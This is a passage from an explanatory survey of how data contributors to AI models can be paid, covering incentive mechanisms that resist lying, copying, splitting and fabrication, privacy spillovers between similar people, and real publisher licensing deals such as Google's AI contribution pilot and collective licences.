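A similar rule, also based on Myerson's work, pays a seller its reported cost plus an amount that depends on how much data the operator would still buy from it at higher reported costs. Fan and colleagues prove that no other rule can pay sellers less while keeping them honest and willing to take part. When the operator can freely choose how much to buy from each seller, this rule and VCG give the same payments.

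In the main simulation, one buyer combined data from three sellers to estimate an average. A seller whose true cost factor was 5 did best by reporting 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Shapley payments. The false report of 8 raised the combined cost of errors and data by about 8 per cent. The paper gives an increase of only 2 per cent under leave-one-out payments, but calculates it for a report of 6 instead of 9, so the true increase is probably larger. The simulation assumes that sellers calculate perfectly and does not show how often real sellers would lie.

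Getting contributors to report their costs honestly can be expensive. The two hospitals in the earlier example have recordings worth $86,000 together and nothing separately, and their costs are $5,000 and $50,000. VCG would pay them $117,000 in total, which is more than the recordings are worth. Fan and colleagues have no solution for such complementary data. They also prove that if buyers can lie about what the data is worth to them, no rule can keep everyone honest, leave nobody worse off, avoid a deficit and still choose the best trades.

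The idea is simpler when the buyer must buy a whole dataset or none of it. If A's and B's datasets are equally good and cost $40,000 and $60,000, a manufacturer that needs only one should buy from A and pay $60,000, the highest cost A could report and still be chosen. A then gains nothing by exaggerating its cost. *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to many sellers, ranked by reported cost relative to the quality and usefulness of their data. However, its selection step only keeps the sellers' reported costs within the budget, so the payments can exceed it. With a budget of $100,000, the buyer would choose both A and B and owe each $60,000, or $120,000 in total.

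### When one person's data reveals another's

A seller's data can also affect people who are not part of the deal, as when the MIT students gave away their friends' email addresses for a pizza. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, argue that this happens less obviously whenever people resemble each other, because one person's data then reveals information about the others. In their account, these effects push the price of personal data far below the harm its sale causes.

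Suppose a platform wants to predict what two sisters will buy, and their tastes are very similar (correlation ρ = 0.9). Knowing either sister's tastes perfectly would be worth $100 to the platform, but each would value her lost privacy at $200, so neither should sell her data. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, one sister's data removes half of the platform's uncertainty about her and about 40 per cent of its uncertainty about her sister.

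| | Only one sells | Both sell |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty removed | 50% for the seller, 40% for her sister | 63% for each |
| Lowest price a seller accepts | $100 | $44 |
| Privacy lost | $100 for the seller, $81 for her sister | $125 for each |
| Platform's profit | −$10 | $37 |

If v is the value of a sister's privacy, a lone seller needs v/2 to make up for what she reveals about herself. If both sell, each needs only

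v × (2 − ρ²)² / (2 × (4 − ρ²))

When both sisters sell their data, each accepts a lower price because the other has already revealed much of the same information. The platform pays $89 for both sisters' data, less than the $100 it would need to pay if only one sold. Each sister receives $44 but loses privacy she values at $125, so she ends up $81 worse off. She would still lose $81 if she refused while her sister sold, so refusing would not help her. A low price is therefore poor evidence that people care little about privacy.

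A low price does not always mean that people are selling too much data. If each sister valued her privacy at $50 instead of $200, the sale would do more good than harm, although the platform would keep most of the gain. The market leads people to sell too much when those who value their privacy highly resemble others who sell, or resemble each other.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. A tax set separately for each person would work in theory, but they consider it impractical. They propose an intermediary that removes from each person's data whatever it reveals about others. Unlike anonymisation, this would protect people who didn't sell their data, but it would also remove the shared patterns that many models need to learn.

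### Too much data or too little

The hoarding that Jones and Tonetti describe implies the opposite, that markets share too little data, because it keeps useful data from other firms. In the sisters' case, sharing affects other people mainly by reducing their privacy, and the buyer pays only for the extra information each seller reveals. The two arguments concern different side effects, so both can be right about the same economy. Too little sharing seems more likely for recordings of road surfaces, which reveal little about anyone, and too much for genetic data, which reveals a great deal about relatives.

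Acemoglu and colleagues' model concerns predictions about particular people, but similar reasoning may apply to creative work. Suppose nine photographers with similar styles sell their pictures to the developer of an image generator. If a tenth refuses, his refusal will do little to stop the generator from competing with him. He may therefore accept a price far below the income he expects to lose.

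### Resale

A buyer can clean up a dataset and resell it, often for more than the original seller received. *Incentivizing Data Trading via Profit Reallocation* (Ma, Xin and colleagues, 2026) studies a chain of such sales in which every payment is shared among all the earlier sellers.

Suppose Hospital A sells recordings to a data company that can resell them for either $100,000 or $40,000, with equal probability, and only the company knows which. If A keeps only the first payment, it does best to ask for $100,000, which gets a sale half the time and earns $50,000 on average. If A also receives half of the resale income, it does better to ask for only $20,000, which the company always accepts. A then earns $55,000 on average, and nobody misses out on useful data. The share lets A benefit from a lucrative resale without guessing how much to charge.

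Ma and colleagues proved that sharing later income never reduces trade in their model, provided that data is always worth more than it costs to process and that values scale in proportion along the chain. They also simulated chains of six participants with four patterns of value, three of which broke at least one of these conditions. Sharing each payment equally among the earlier sellers increased the number of trades by 120 per cent and the total benefit by 50 per cent on average. But when both conditions failed, the original owner and the first buyer were slightly worse off.

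In a second paper, *Profit Reallocation Mechanisms in Tree-based Data Trading* (2026), Ma and colleagues allow each owner to sell to several buyers. With 63 participants, equal sharing increased trades by 289 per cent and the total benefit by 112 per cent, but the values were randomly generated rather than taken from a real market. The paper leaves collusion and fake identities for later work. A reseller could create fake companies to collect more shares, or resell the data privately and pay nothing. Each buyer in the model also has only one possible supplier, so a reseller never takes customers from the original owner. Hospital A might well refuse to sell if its buyer could offer the same recordings more cheaply.

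### Competition between sellers

Prices may also fail to settle when several sellers compete. *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studies markets with a few sellers, where buyers have fixed budgets and can buy part of a dataset.

In a version of their example, ten start-ups have $1,000 each and a large company has $10,000. For the start-ups, dataset 1 is ten times as useful as dataset 2. The large company wants only dataset 1. If dataset 1 costs $10,000 and dataset 2 costs $1,000, the start-ups spend everything on part of dataset 1. Its seller earns $20,000 and the other seller earns nothing. The second seller then cuts its price to $990, which wins over the start-ups and brings in $9,900. The first seller wins them back by charging $9,900. The sellers keep undercutting each other until dataset 1 costs about $5,000. At that point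 its seller earns more by returning to $10,000, because it gets the large company's full budget and whatever the start-ups have left after buying dataset 2. The second seller then raises its price too, and the cycle repeats.

A data seller never runs out of stock, so it can always gain by cutting its price to take a rival's customers. This makes data prices less stable than crop prices, since a farmer who has sold the whole harvest gains nothing from a lower price. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove that in some data markets, whatever the prices, at least one seller could raise its income by more than 36 per cent by changing its own price. Prices are somewhat more stable if sellers can charge more per record for larger purchases. There is then always a set of prices at which no seller could more than double its income by switching to a flat rate. This guarantee is weak, because a seller that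 could earn 90 per cent more would surely switch.

Prices did settle in all their simulations, which used real news data to predict share prices, so endless cycles may be rare. Their model also assumes that each seller's data adds new information. If A's and B's recordings are nearly interchangeable, a buyer needs only one set, and competition could push the price close to zero. A and B might not do better selling through a central platform. Joseph, Song and Ray Chaudhury point out that a platform maximizing revenue may choose one of several equally valuable datasets and pay the other owners nothing.

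### What an ordinary person's data would earn

Supporters of treating data as labour, such as the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl, want people to be paid something like a wage for the data they produce. A data dividend would instead give everyone a share of the income from data, regardless of what they contributed.

Either payment would probably be small for most people. Suppose a developer paid $1 billion for a collection of 32 trillion tokens, the size of DeepSeek's, and divided the money among contributors according to how much text each had supplied. Someone who had posted 100,000 words online over ten years would receive about $4. A dividend could draw on far more money, but it would also have more recipients. Acemoglu and colleagues put Facebook's monthly users at almost 2.5 billion. If that many people shared $100 billion a year, each would receive about $40.

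These sums depend mainly on how much money one assumes is available, and individual payments could differ widely from the average. A doctor who labels rare heart defects could earn much more than someone who posts holiday pictures, because few other people can supply the same data. Such a wage could encourage people to produce useful data. People would receive an equal dividend whether or not they contributed, so it would not give them that incentive and would have to be justified on grounds of fairness.

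Contributors could demand a much higher price by bargaining collectively, because a developer loses more when they leave together. Under the scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, if the owners of 90 per cent of a 1.4-trillion-token collection withdrew at once, the model's loss would rise by about four times the sum of the increases if each owner left while the others stayed. Contributors would have less power over text the developer had already copied, unless the law required the developer to stop using it.

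The sisters would benefit even more from an agreement. If both refused to sell, the platform would have to offer one of them $100 before the other would accept $44. The total of $144 would exceed the information's $125 value, so the platform would give up. Neither sister would be tempted to break the agreement for less than $100, because she would lose more in privacy than she gained in money. Writers without this privacy concern would find it harder to keep an agreement, because any one of them could accept a modest payment for text that was already public while the others kept pressing for a better deal. A union of independent sellers that fixed prices might also break competition law.

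## How rewards can resist copied, split and fabricated data

A contributor can often raise its score without improving anyone's model by entering the same recordings twice under different names, dividing one dataset among several accounts, or having a program invent recordings. These tricks cost far less than collecting real data, so a reward meant to attract more data may mostly attract copied, split or fabricated data. Hospital A is unlikely to pose as two hospitals, but a marketplace that deals with thousands of strangers may not know who they are.

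### Copies and false names

Suppose two sellers, A and B, have identical data, and a model trained on it is worth 1. The Shapley value gives each seller a half. If A enters its data again under a second name, there are three identical entries worth a third each, so A receives two thirds. The model is no better, so A's gain comes out of B's share.

Agarwal and colleagues, who give this example, propose reducing a dataset's reward when it resembles others on sale. They multiply each Shapley value by e^(−λs), where s is the sum of the dataset's similarities to all the others and λ sets the strength of the discount. Similarity is 1 for an exact copy and 0 for unrelated data. They prove that copying is no longer profitable when λ is about 0.69, which halves a dataset's reward for every exact copy of it.

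| | A enters once | A enters twice |
|---|---|---|
| A's total reward | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| B's reward | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Left unpaid | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The discount withholds half of the model's worth even when both sellers are honest. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a market that cannot tell who is behind each name cannot both pay sellers in full and protect against copying. The discount also lets sellers hurt a rival, since A's copy lowers A's reward by 0.08 and B's by 0.17.

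Another approach changes how much weight the score gives to groups of different sizes. A copy earns its score in groups that do not yet contain the original, and these are mostly small. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) finds that scores resist copying better when they put more weight on medium-sized and large groups, as the Banzhaf value does. In the example, the Banzhaf value gives A and B a half each. If A uses two names, it gets a quarter for each, so its total is still a half. A third name lowers that total to three eighths. But A's second name also reduces B's score to a quarter, so the scores no longer add up to 1. If the operator scales them up to pay out the full amount, A gets two thirds again.

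### Splitting a dataset among shell companies

A contributor can also gain by splitting its data without copying any of it. Suppose Hospitals A and B have 200 similar recordings each, and a model is worth 50 points with 100 recordings, 70 with 200, 80 with 300 and 86 with 400. The Shapley value gives each hospital 43 points. If A splits its recordings equally between two subsidiaries and registers them separately, the subsidiaries get 47.3 points together and B gets 38.7.

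Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. They prove that it raises the owner's total score on average when the gains from extra data shrink by less and less as the dataset grows, which is the usual shape of a learning curve. To prevent it, they calculate a Shapley value for every recording and add up the values for each owner. A then gets 43 points however it divides its recordings. They prove that this is the only rule that meets group versions of Shapley's conditions and keeps a group's score the same however the other data is grouped.

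Scoring single recordings requires far more computation than scoring whole datasets, so Lee and colleagues also designed a faster way to estimate an owner's total. In an artificial game with up to 256 data points, it was more accurate overall than seven other methods given the same number of evaluations.

They then trained an image generator on the logos of four brands, using 30 pictures of each, and divided royalties for the logos it produced. When they split Google's pictures into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's, the older method of scoring whole groups gave those two brands larger royalties. Their shares even exceeded Vodafone's for images of Vodafone's own logo. Under the new rule, the shares hardly changed.

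The rule does not stop copying, because an owner who enters a recording twice collects two scores for it. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates first, but they consider protection against both tricks an open problem.

### Treating near-copies as one

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proves that no rule can pay every registered name its exact Shapley value and also make false names unprofitable. Its method therefore scores clusters of similar data instead of names. Software links records that look like copies, based on evidence such as matching source labels or measured similarity, and puts linked records in one cluster. It replaces exact duplicates with a single record, calculates a Shapley or similar value for each cluster, and divides that value among the names in the cluster.

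The test used artificial data from eight contributors with 60 examples each. The table shows a cheating contributor's total payment as a multiple of what it would have earned honestly, averaged over 50 runs.

| Trick | Shapley | Banzhaf | Shapley with near-copies merged | Shapley with true owners known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split data among three names | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Enter exact copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
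| Enter slightly altered copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Merging near-copies removed the profit from copying but not from splitting, because the parts of a split dataset need not resemble each other. To stop splitting, the operator needs to know who owns each account, for example from identity checks or licence records, which means contributors lose some privacy. The Banzhaf value made both copying and splitting unprofitable in these tests, but only without the rescaling that an operator with a fixed budget would need.

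Merging can also go wrong when honest contributors have similar data. In one test, the software wrongly linked separate owners' data 40 per cent of the time and divided each cluster's payment equally among the names in it. The cheating contributor then earned 2.46 times what it would have earned honestly, more than under the ordinary Shapley value. Dividing the payment according to the number of distinct records each name supplied reduced this effect by more than half.

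The right threshold for similarity depends on the data. On a scale where 1 means identical, thresholds of 0.90 or more made near-copies unprofitable in a collection of photographs. For news articles, thresholds up to 0.90 worked, but at 0.95 and above a cheat still earned about 78 per cent extra. Burnat and Davidson devised a way to predict a suitable range before any payments begin. For a new image collection, their method predicted that thresholds above 0.78 would work. In the test, 0.75 failed and 0.80 worked.

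### Payment in order of arrival

Some schemes reward honest data without considering what the pool already contains. *Budget-Bounded Incentives for Federated Learning* (2022) points out that participants can then earn rewards for redundant data, and total rewards may exceed the model's value. It proposes paying for each contribution's influence on the model, which keeps total rewards in proportion to the model's value.

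Harris and Waggoner (2019), in *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, describe a simple version for a public model that anyone can help train. A sponsor puts up a bounty and a secret test set, and each contributor earns the amount by which its data lowers the loss:

reward = loss before the contribution − loss after it

If Hospitals A, B and C join in that order in the earlier example of overlapping data, they earn 60, 2 and 24 points, which add up to the model's worth of 86. A copy submitted later earns nothing, and a contributor that submits its data in two consecutive parts earns the same total as it would by submitting it all at once.

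However, B gets almost nothing because it came second, even though its data is as good as A's. This encourages contributors to join early when their data overlaps, but it can make them wait when their data is complementary. If two datasets are useful only together, whoever contributes second earns the whole reward, so neither owner wants to go first.

The sponsor could also cheat by using a test set with wrong answers and secretly submitting data to match. Harris and Waggoner therefore make the sponsor commit to the test set in advance and reveal a random tenth of it, so contributors can check that part before they take part in the scheme. Any unearned bounty stays locked, so the sponsor has no reason to make the contributors fail.

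### Checking reports without knowing the truth

An invented recording need not resemble any real one, so a search for copies may miss it. A trustworthy test set would help, but an operator often has none. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) describes *peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, as a way to get truthful information when there is no verifiable truth to compare it with. The operator uses each person's report to predict what someone else will report, and pays that person more when the prediction is good.

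Suppose doctors at Hospitals A and B separately label each child's ECG as "weak" or "normal", and are paid when their labels agree. One child in ten gets the label "weak". The condition is hard to see, so when A's doctor notices it, there is only a 40 per cent chance that B's doctor does too. A's doctor would then be more likely to be paid for reporting "normal" than for reporting what they saw.

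To avoid this, the operator treats A's report as a prediction. "Weak" predicts a 40 per cent chance that B reports "weak", and "normal" predicts a chance of 6.7 per cent. The payment is

1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if B reports "weak" and 0 if B reports "normal". This formula pays most on average when the prediction equals the true probability.

| What A's doctor sees | Average payment for the honest label | Average payment for the other label |
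|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Normal | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Honesty is now A's best choice in both cases, as long as B is honest and the operator has the right probabilities.

*Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (2020) extends the idea to whole datasets by paying each contributor for how well its data predicts the other contributors' data. The method requires the data to follow certain standard statistical patterns, which images and text seldom do. Sim and colleagues also point out that with only two contributors, the method may pay the same amount for a small dataset as for a much more informative one.

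### The Cramér–von Mises mechanism

Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, remove this restriction. Their mechanism adapts the Cramér–von Mises test, which statisticians use to judge whether two sets of numbers come from the same source. To check A's recordings, the operator does the following:

1. It pools the other hospitals' recordings and takes out one at random.
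2. It reduces every recording to a number, such as the child's heart rate.
3. It calculates the share of the remaining pooled recordings whose heart rate is no higher than the one it took out.
4. It estimates the same share from A's recordings, making the best possible guess on the assumption that they are genuine.
5. It squares the difference between the two shares. This is A's penalty, and a lower penalty brings a higher reward.

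For complex data, the operator repeats the calculation with hundreds of numbers from a neural network and averages the penalties.

Hospital A gains nothing on average by altering its recordings, because the operator already makes the best guess that A's real data allows. More real data improves the guess. If the other hospitals have about 1,000 recordings and heart rates vary continuously, A's expected penalty is at most 0.0018 with 100 recordings and 0.0010 with 200.

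This makes honesty an exact equilibrium under three main conditions. The other contributors must be honest, everyone's data must come from the same population, and the operator must know, before seeing any data, how likely each possible population is. The proof also assumes that A can base a false submission only on its own data, because if A had seen B's recordings, it could copy them and look perfectly honest.

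For images and text, nobody can realistically meet the condition about prior knowledge. Clinton and colleagues therefore offer a simpler version that estimates the share directly from A's data, optionally topped up with some of the others' recordings. They prove that lying can then lower the expected penalty by at most

(1/4) × (1/n + 1/z)

where n is the number of recordings behind the estimate and z is the number it is compared with. This limit shrinks as the pool grows, but the guarantee is weaker than it looks. An honest contributor's expected penalty is never above the same limit, and no penalty can be negative, so the theorem does not rule out a lie that removes the penalty entirely. The case for the simpler version therefore depends on experiments.

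In one simulation of yes-or-no data, contributors added random answers or answers based on their own averages. Three standard statistical comparisons each rewarded at least one of these tricks, while the full version of the new mechanism penalised both. Clinton and colleagues tested the simpler version on photographs of flowers and questions about articles. One contributor doubled its dataset with fakes from a small language model or image generator, and the others were honest.

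| Contributor's real data | Penalty if honest | Penalty with fakes added |
|---|---|---|
| 500 sentences | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |
| 2,500 sentences | 0.00003 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 photographs | 0.0002 | 0.0032 |

The standard comparisons also detected these fakes, so the tests on real data do not show that the new mechanism is better. Both generators were small, and fakes from a stronger one could be harder to detect.

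### A hidden test set

Comparing contributors with each other rewards data that resembles everyone else's, whereas the Shapley value gives more credit for useful data that nobody else has. In their 2026 paper, Sim and colleagues combine honesty with this kind of fairness by using a test set that no contributor has seen. They value a group's data as

v = log p(test set given the data) − log p(test set)

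where p is the probability that the model gives to the test records. They then calculate each contributor's Shapley value from these group values. Submitting every recording three times makes the model too sure of itself, so it gives a lower probability to any test record that it predicts badly. Ordinary accuracy would be a weaker check, because a contributor could change the model's probabilities without changing its most likely answers.

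Honesty is an equilibrium if the contributors agree on the statistical model, the test set comes from the population of interest, and each contributor expects the others to be honest. Sim and colleagues also assume that nobody enters under two names, so this mechanism needs separate protection against splitting.

The researchers tested five kinds of dishonesty with three contributors and four datasets, including one on heart disease. In each test, one contributor withheld half its data, submitted it three times, added errors to the labels, added errors to the measurements, or invented mislabelled examples. In the main tests, that contributor would have earned the most by being honest. But when the researchers added enough errors to the test set itself, withholding or mislabelling data sometimes earned a higher reward. A limited budget also weakened the incentive to be honest. When rewards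 were capped, submitting the data three times could earn as much as submitting it once, because both reached the cap.

An operator without a test set can reserve part of each contributor's data and use it to score the other contributors. In the experiments, contributors still received the largest rewards by being honest, as long as nobody's reward depended on their own reserved data. However, a contributor who invented mislabelled examples also lowered the other contributors' rewards, because the operator tested the others' data against the false examples. A company might accept a smaller reward in order to reduce a rival's.

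### Overstated value in federated learning

Contributors can cheat in another way in federated learning, because the server never sees their records. To calculate Shapley values for parts of each dataset, the server asks participants to retrain the model on many combinations of those parts. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) show in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* that a participant can train on data other than what the server requested, making some of these models better or worse as needed to raise its own score.

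In experiments with three participants, the attack raised the cheat's Shapley value by 106 to 210 per cent, and the gain came entirely out of the other participants' values. It raised one leave-one-out value more than 500-fold, mainly because the value without cheating was close to zero. The false scores also led to worse choices of data. In one test, a model trained on the two highest-scoring parts was 89.9 per cent accurate when everyone was honest and 83.5 per cent after the attack.

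Their remedy, Truth-Shapley, calculates each participant's score only from combinations of whole datasets. A participant that uses worse data then lowers its own score, so honesty is the best choice for a participant that believes its full dataset produces the best model. In the experiments, the attack no longer had any effect.

Truth-Shapley scores whole datasets, so a participant can gain by splitting its data among several names. Lee and colleagues' rule prevents this by scoring every record separately, but in federated learning that would let participants manipulate the test models again. An operator can use Truth-Shapley if it can check identities, or Lee and colleagues' rule if it can inspect the records, but neither is safe for a federated project with anonymous participants.

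Participants may also send misleading updates during ordinary training. Hospital B, which mostly treats newborns, might exaggerate its updates so that the shared model suits its own patients better. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) shows that differences between participants' data can create an incentive to do this even when nobody wants to do harm. It proposes payments between participants that add up to zero and make honest updates approximately the best choice.

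### Deposits

An operator can ask contributors for a deposit, since it cannot easily fine a stranger who has disappeared. Harris and Waggoner suggest this for projects that have no test set. A contributor pays the deposit when submitting a labeled example. After a waiting period of perhaps a week, the contributor gets the deposit back if the current model's prediction matches the label. If it doesn't match, contributors whose earlier data passed this check can claim shares of the deposit, which gives them a reason to correct bad data before its sender gets a refund.

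Harris and Waggoner simulated this with film reviews and a model already trained on 8 per cent of the data. A malicious contributor spent about twice as much on deposits as an honest one but submitted data only a sixth as often. The model stayed accurate and the honest contributor made a profit. Real attackers may be richer or more patient. *Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (Harris, 2020) later compared several types of model under the scheme, tracking their accuracy and the balances of good and bad contributors.

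The scheme works only if the model is already fairly accurate. Harris and Waggoner acknowledge that honest contributors can lose money on ambiguous examples, such as a review that calls a film "okay", and that it is tempting to submit only examples that the model already gets right. But the pool should also include examples that the model gets wrong. A deposit also deters people with little money, however good their data is.

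### Unusual data, collusion and lazy agreement

Honest data can look false because it is unusual. Suppose Hospital B treats newborns, whose hearts beat much faster than older children's, and all of its heart rates are higher than any at A or C. If the operator used the simpler Cramér–von Mises mechanism with heart rate alone and no topping up, B's expected penalty would be about 0.33, roughly 180 times that of an ordinary hospital with 100 recordings. Sending more recordings would not reduce it. Yet B's recordings may be the most useful in the pool. The operator could compare newborns only with newborns, but that requires another hospital that treats them. The operator could also reward B properly by using a hidden test set that includes newborns.

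Contributors can also coordinate to submit fabricated data. If B and C submit recordings from the same generator, their recordings will match and A's real ones will look suspicious. Clinton and colleagues' experiments do not test this, because all the other contributors in them are honest. One person with several accounts could do the same alone, so comparing contributors with each other also requires protection against false identities. A hidden test set is much harder to defeat, as long as the colluders cannot see or influence it.

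Even without a conspiracy, honesty is often only one of several equilibria. Suppose both doctors in the example label every ECG "normal" without looking at it. Each earns 0.996 per ECG, compared with an average of 0.92 when both are honest, and neither gains by being the only one to change. The operator could instead pay for how much more often the doctors agree about the same ECG than about different ones. Honest doctors agree 88 per cent of the time on the same ECG and 82 per cent on different ones, so they earn something, while doctors who always report "normal" earn nothing. But doctors could still earn a reward by coordinating on something easy to see, such as using the label "weak" for every trace with a faster heartbeat.

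*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) aims to make honesty the obvious choice among the equilibria. Sim and colleagues argue that contributors will prefer honesty under their mechanism because the total expected reward is highest when everyone's data is genuine. This gives the group a good reason to be honest, but one member could still receive a larger reward when the total is smaller.

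Audits avoid most of these difficulties where the operator can check some data directly. Burnat and Davidson recommend audits and legal enforcement against false content, which their own method cannot detect. For the hospitals, an independent specialist could reread the ultrasounds behind a random sample of recordings, which would protect B's unusual data and expose a lie that B and C had agreed on. If inventing a recording saves a hospital $1,000 and audits catch one fake in twenty, the penalty for each discovered fake would have to exceed $20,000 to deter fabrication. A hospital could sign a contract with such penalties, but few individual contributors could afford the risk of an auditor's mistake.

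## How data contributors are paid in practice

Developers seldom try to measure how much a contributor's data improves their models. They pay for things that are easier to count or negotiate, such as access to an archive, a visit from a crawler, a page used in an answer or an hour of an expert's time. What developers pay for affects which contributors earn money and what those contributors have reason to produce.

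### Lump-sum licences

The largest known payments to publishers are fixed fees for the use of a whole archive, usually for several years. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, licensed its content to OpenAI for $250 million over five years (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026). It also has a deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year (Tobitt, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, 2026). OpenAI's deals with India's two largest newspaper groups could be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year. Many companies keep the sum secret. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) describes Meta's multi-year deal with the publisher of *Vogue*, which became public at the end of November.

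Publishers and developers negotiate the fee, which depends partly on the law. A developer that has already copied an archive may pay mainly to avoid a lawsuit. The Brazilian newspaper Folha, for example, ended its case against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company. The fee is therefore poor evidence of how much the articles improve a model's accuracy. None of these publishers is known to earn more if its archive proves unusually useful.

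Rob Kelly, a former content-licensing executive who keeps a list of 99 such deals, calls the income almost pure profit because the articles already exist. The fees reward publishers for releasing data, but they lead to new reporting only if publishers choose to spend the money on it. The fees also may not reach the people who wrote the articles, as Rijo (2026) notes in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*.

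Small publishers rarely get such offers, and larger ones may now find them harder to get. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web, counted over 50 major agreements in a year. But *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) quotes a publishing executive who said in October that talks with AI companies had nearly stopped. The Condé Nast deal a month later suggests that famous publications can still get offers.

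Google says it does not need a licence to train on pages anyone can read for free. Its head of copyright policy told the British parliament that training is statistical analysis and does not copy or retrieve information, according to Digiday. Erickson writes in *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem* that Google does pay for specialised material that is not public, including creative and educational content. A Google policy paper quoted by Press Gazette describes such deals as the most likely to last. Under Google's view of the law, owners can charge it for training only on data they can keep it from accessing.

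### Payment per crawl

A website too small to negotiate can charge crawlers automatically. The start-up TollBit was one of the first to offer this, and says that more than 7,000 publisher sites have installed its technology. Cloudflare followed in July 2025 with a similar service, described in *Introducing pay per crawl*. When a crawler requests a page, software replies with a price set by the site's owner. The crawler receives the page only if its operator pays.

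Few earnings figures are public, but data brokers' prices give some idea of the scale. Pachal reports that Exa, which crawls the web and sells access to what it finds, charges customers $1 per 1,000 pages of full text. At that price, a website would have to serve a million pages to earn $1,000.

Payment per crawl rewards contributors for how often their pages are fetched, which often doesn't match how much the pages are used. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy, who writes for Cloudflare, points out that a crawler may fetch one page once and an AI service may then cite it in thousands of answers, while another page is fetched repeatedly and never used. Cloudflare's data suggests that over half of the traffic from well-behaved crawlers goes to pages that have not changed since the last visit. The crawler would pay for these pages again, even though a model learns nothing new from a second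 copy.

The system also relies on crawlers that identify themselves and stop when denied access. At the *Financial Times*, one trial account tried to open about a million articles in eight hours from 700,000 internet addresses. A developer willing to collect articles this way is unlikely to pay for them.

### Payment for use in answers

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. The software adds text from relevant pages to the user's question, and the model writes its answer from both. This process, called grounding, can improve an answer without changing the model's parameters.

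In July 2026 Cloudflare began changing its system from charging per crawl to paying per use. One partner, the search company Ceramic.ai, pays publishers when their content appears in its results. Another, You.com, lets AI agents buy single articles as needed. Cloudflare describes both as experiments.

Google has a larger scheme, the AI contribution pilot, which covers the Gemini chatbot and two AI features of its search engine. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*, quotes Google's rules, under which a page earns money only if it significantly influences the response while the model is generating it. Google does not pay for a page that only confirms a fact, or for a link that it adds afterwards, so a website can appear as a source in an answer and earn nothing.

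About 100 publishers take part. Rijo (2026), in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, summarises what the news site The Information learned from one participant and from people familiar with the scheme:

| Participant | Reported earnings |
|---|---|
| One that joined early | More than $1 million a year |
| One that joined a few months ago | $50,000 to $60,000 so far |
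| Several smaller sites | Less than $1,000 over several months |

For several small and midsize sites, the money came to less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue. Sites with devoted readers on niche subjects, such as anime and gaming, tended to earn more. Some larger publishers refused to join, hoping for a better offer.

Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that participants see a monthly total but not how it is calculated. Payments go up and down without explanation. Of the commercial schemes, Google's comes closest to paying for a measured contribution, but the contribution is to an answer, and Google both measures it and pays for it. A publisher that suspects its score is too low can't check it and can only leave the program.

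### Collective licences

In September 2025, a group including Reddit, Yahoo and the magazine publisher People Inc. backed a new standard that lets websites state machine-readable terms for AI use. The terms can include payment per crawl or payment only when content helps to generate an answer, according to Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard*. A non-profit collective launched alongside the standard, modelled on ASCAP and BMI, the American societies that have long licensed whole catalogues of music to radio stations and shared the royalties among musicians.

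The collective is now called the Internet Licensing Collective and has more than 3,000 members. Its first commercial customer, announced in November 2026, is Yahoo Scout, an AI service that answers questions. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Yahoo pays one fee for access to all the members' content. The collective would not disclose the amount, but the fee is a percentage of revenue that rises as revenue grows, so a start-up can afford a licence before it makes much money.

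The collective divides the fee according to how an AI product uses each publisher's content and whether it credits the publisher. In an example that Deck (2026) quotes at Nieman Lab, a publisher whose page helps check a fact may receive less than one that the answer names as the source of detailed election results. The scheme resembles Google's, except that the content owners helped write the rules.

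On the day the Yahoo deal was announced, the consultancy Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could pay publishers 15 to 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue. The estimate uses scaling laws for training data and the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which has joined. It may give some indication of the content's total value to developers, but publishers could collect that share only if developers had no cheaper way to get the content.

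Companies can use copyrighted articles in their internal AI systems under an older kind of collective licence. The Copyright Clearance Center, an American licensing organisation, added these rights to its annual licence in 2024 (NISO, 2024). They cover only internal use, so a developer could not use the licence to train a public chatbot.

### Whether deals are moving away from training

Kelly finds that in 2024 the vast majority of announced deals included training. Training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 per cent of deals, and use in answers is catching up. The new schemes at Google, Cloudflare and Yahoo make this shift plausible, but its size is uncertain because the two figures measure different things. A contract mainly about answers that also allowed training would count towards the 2024 figure but not the current one.

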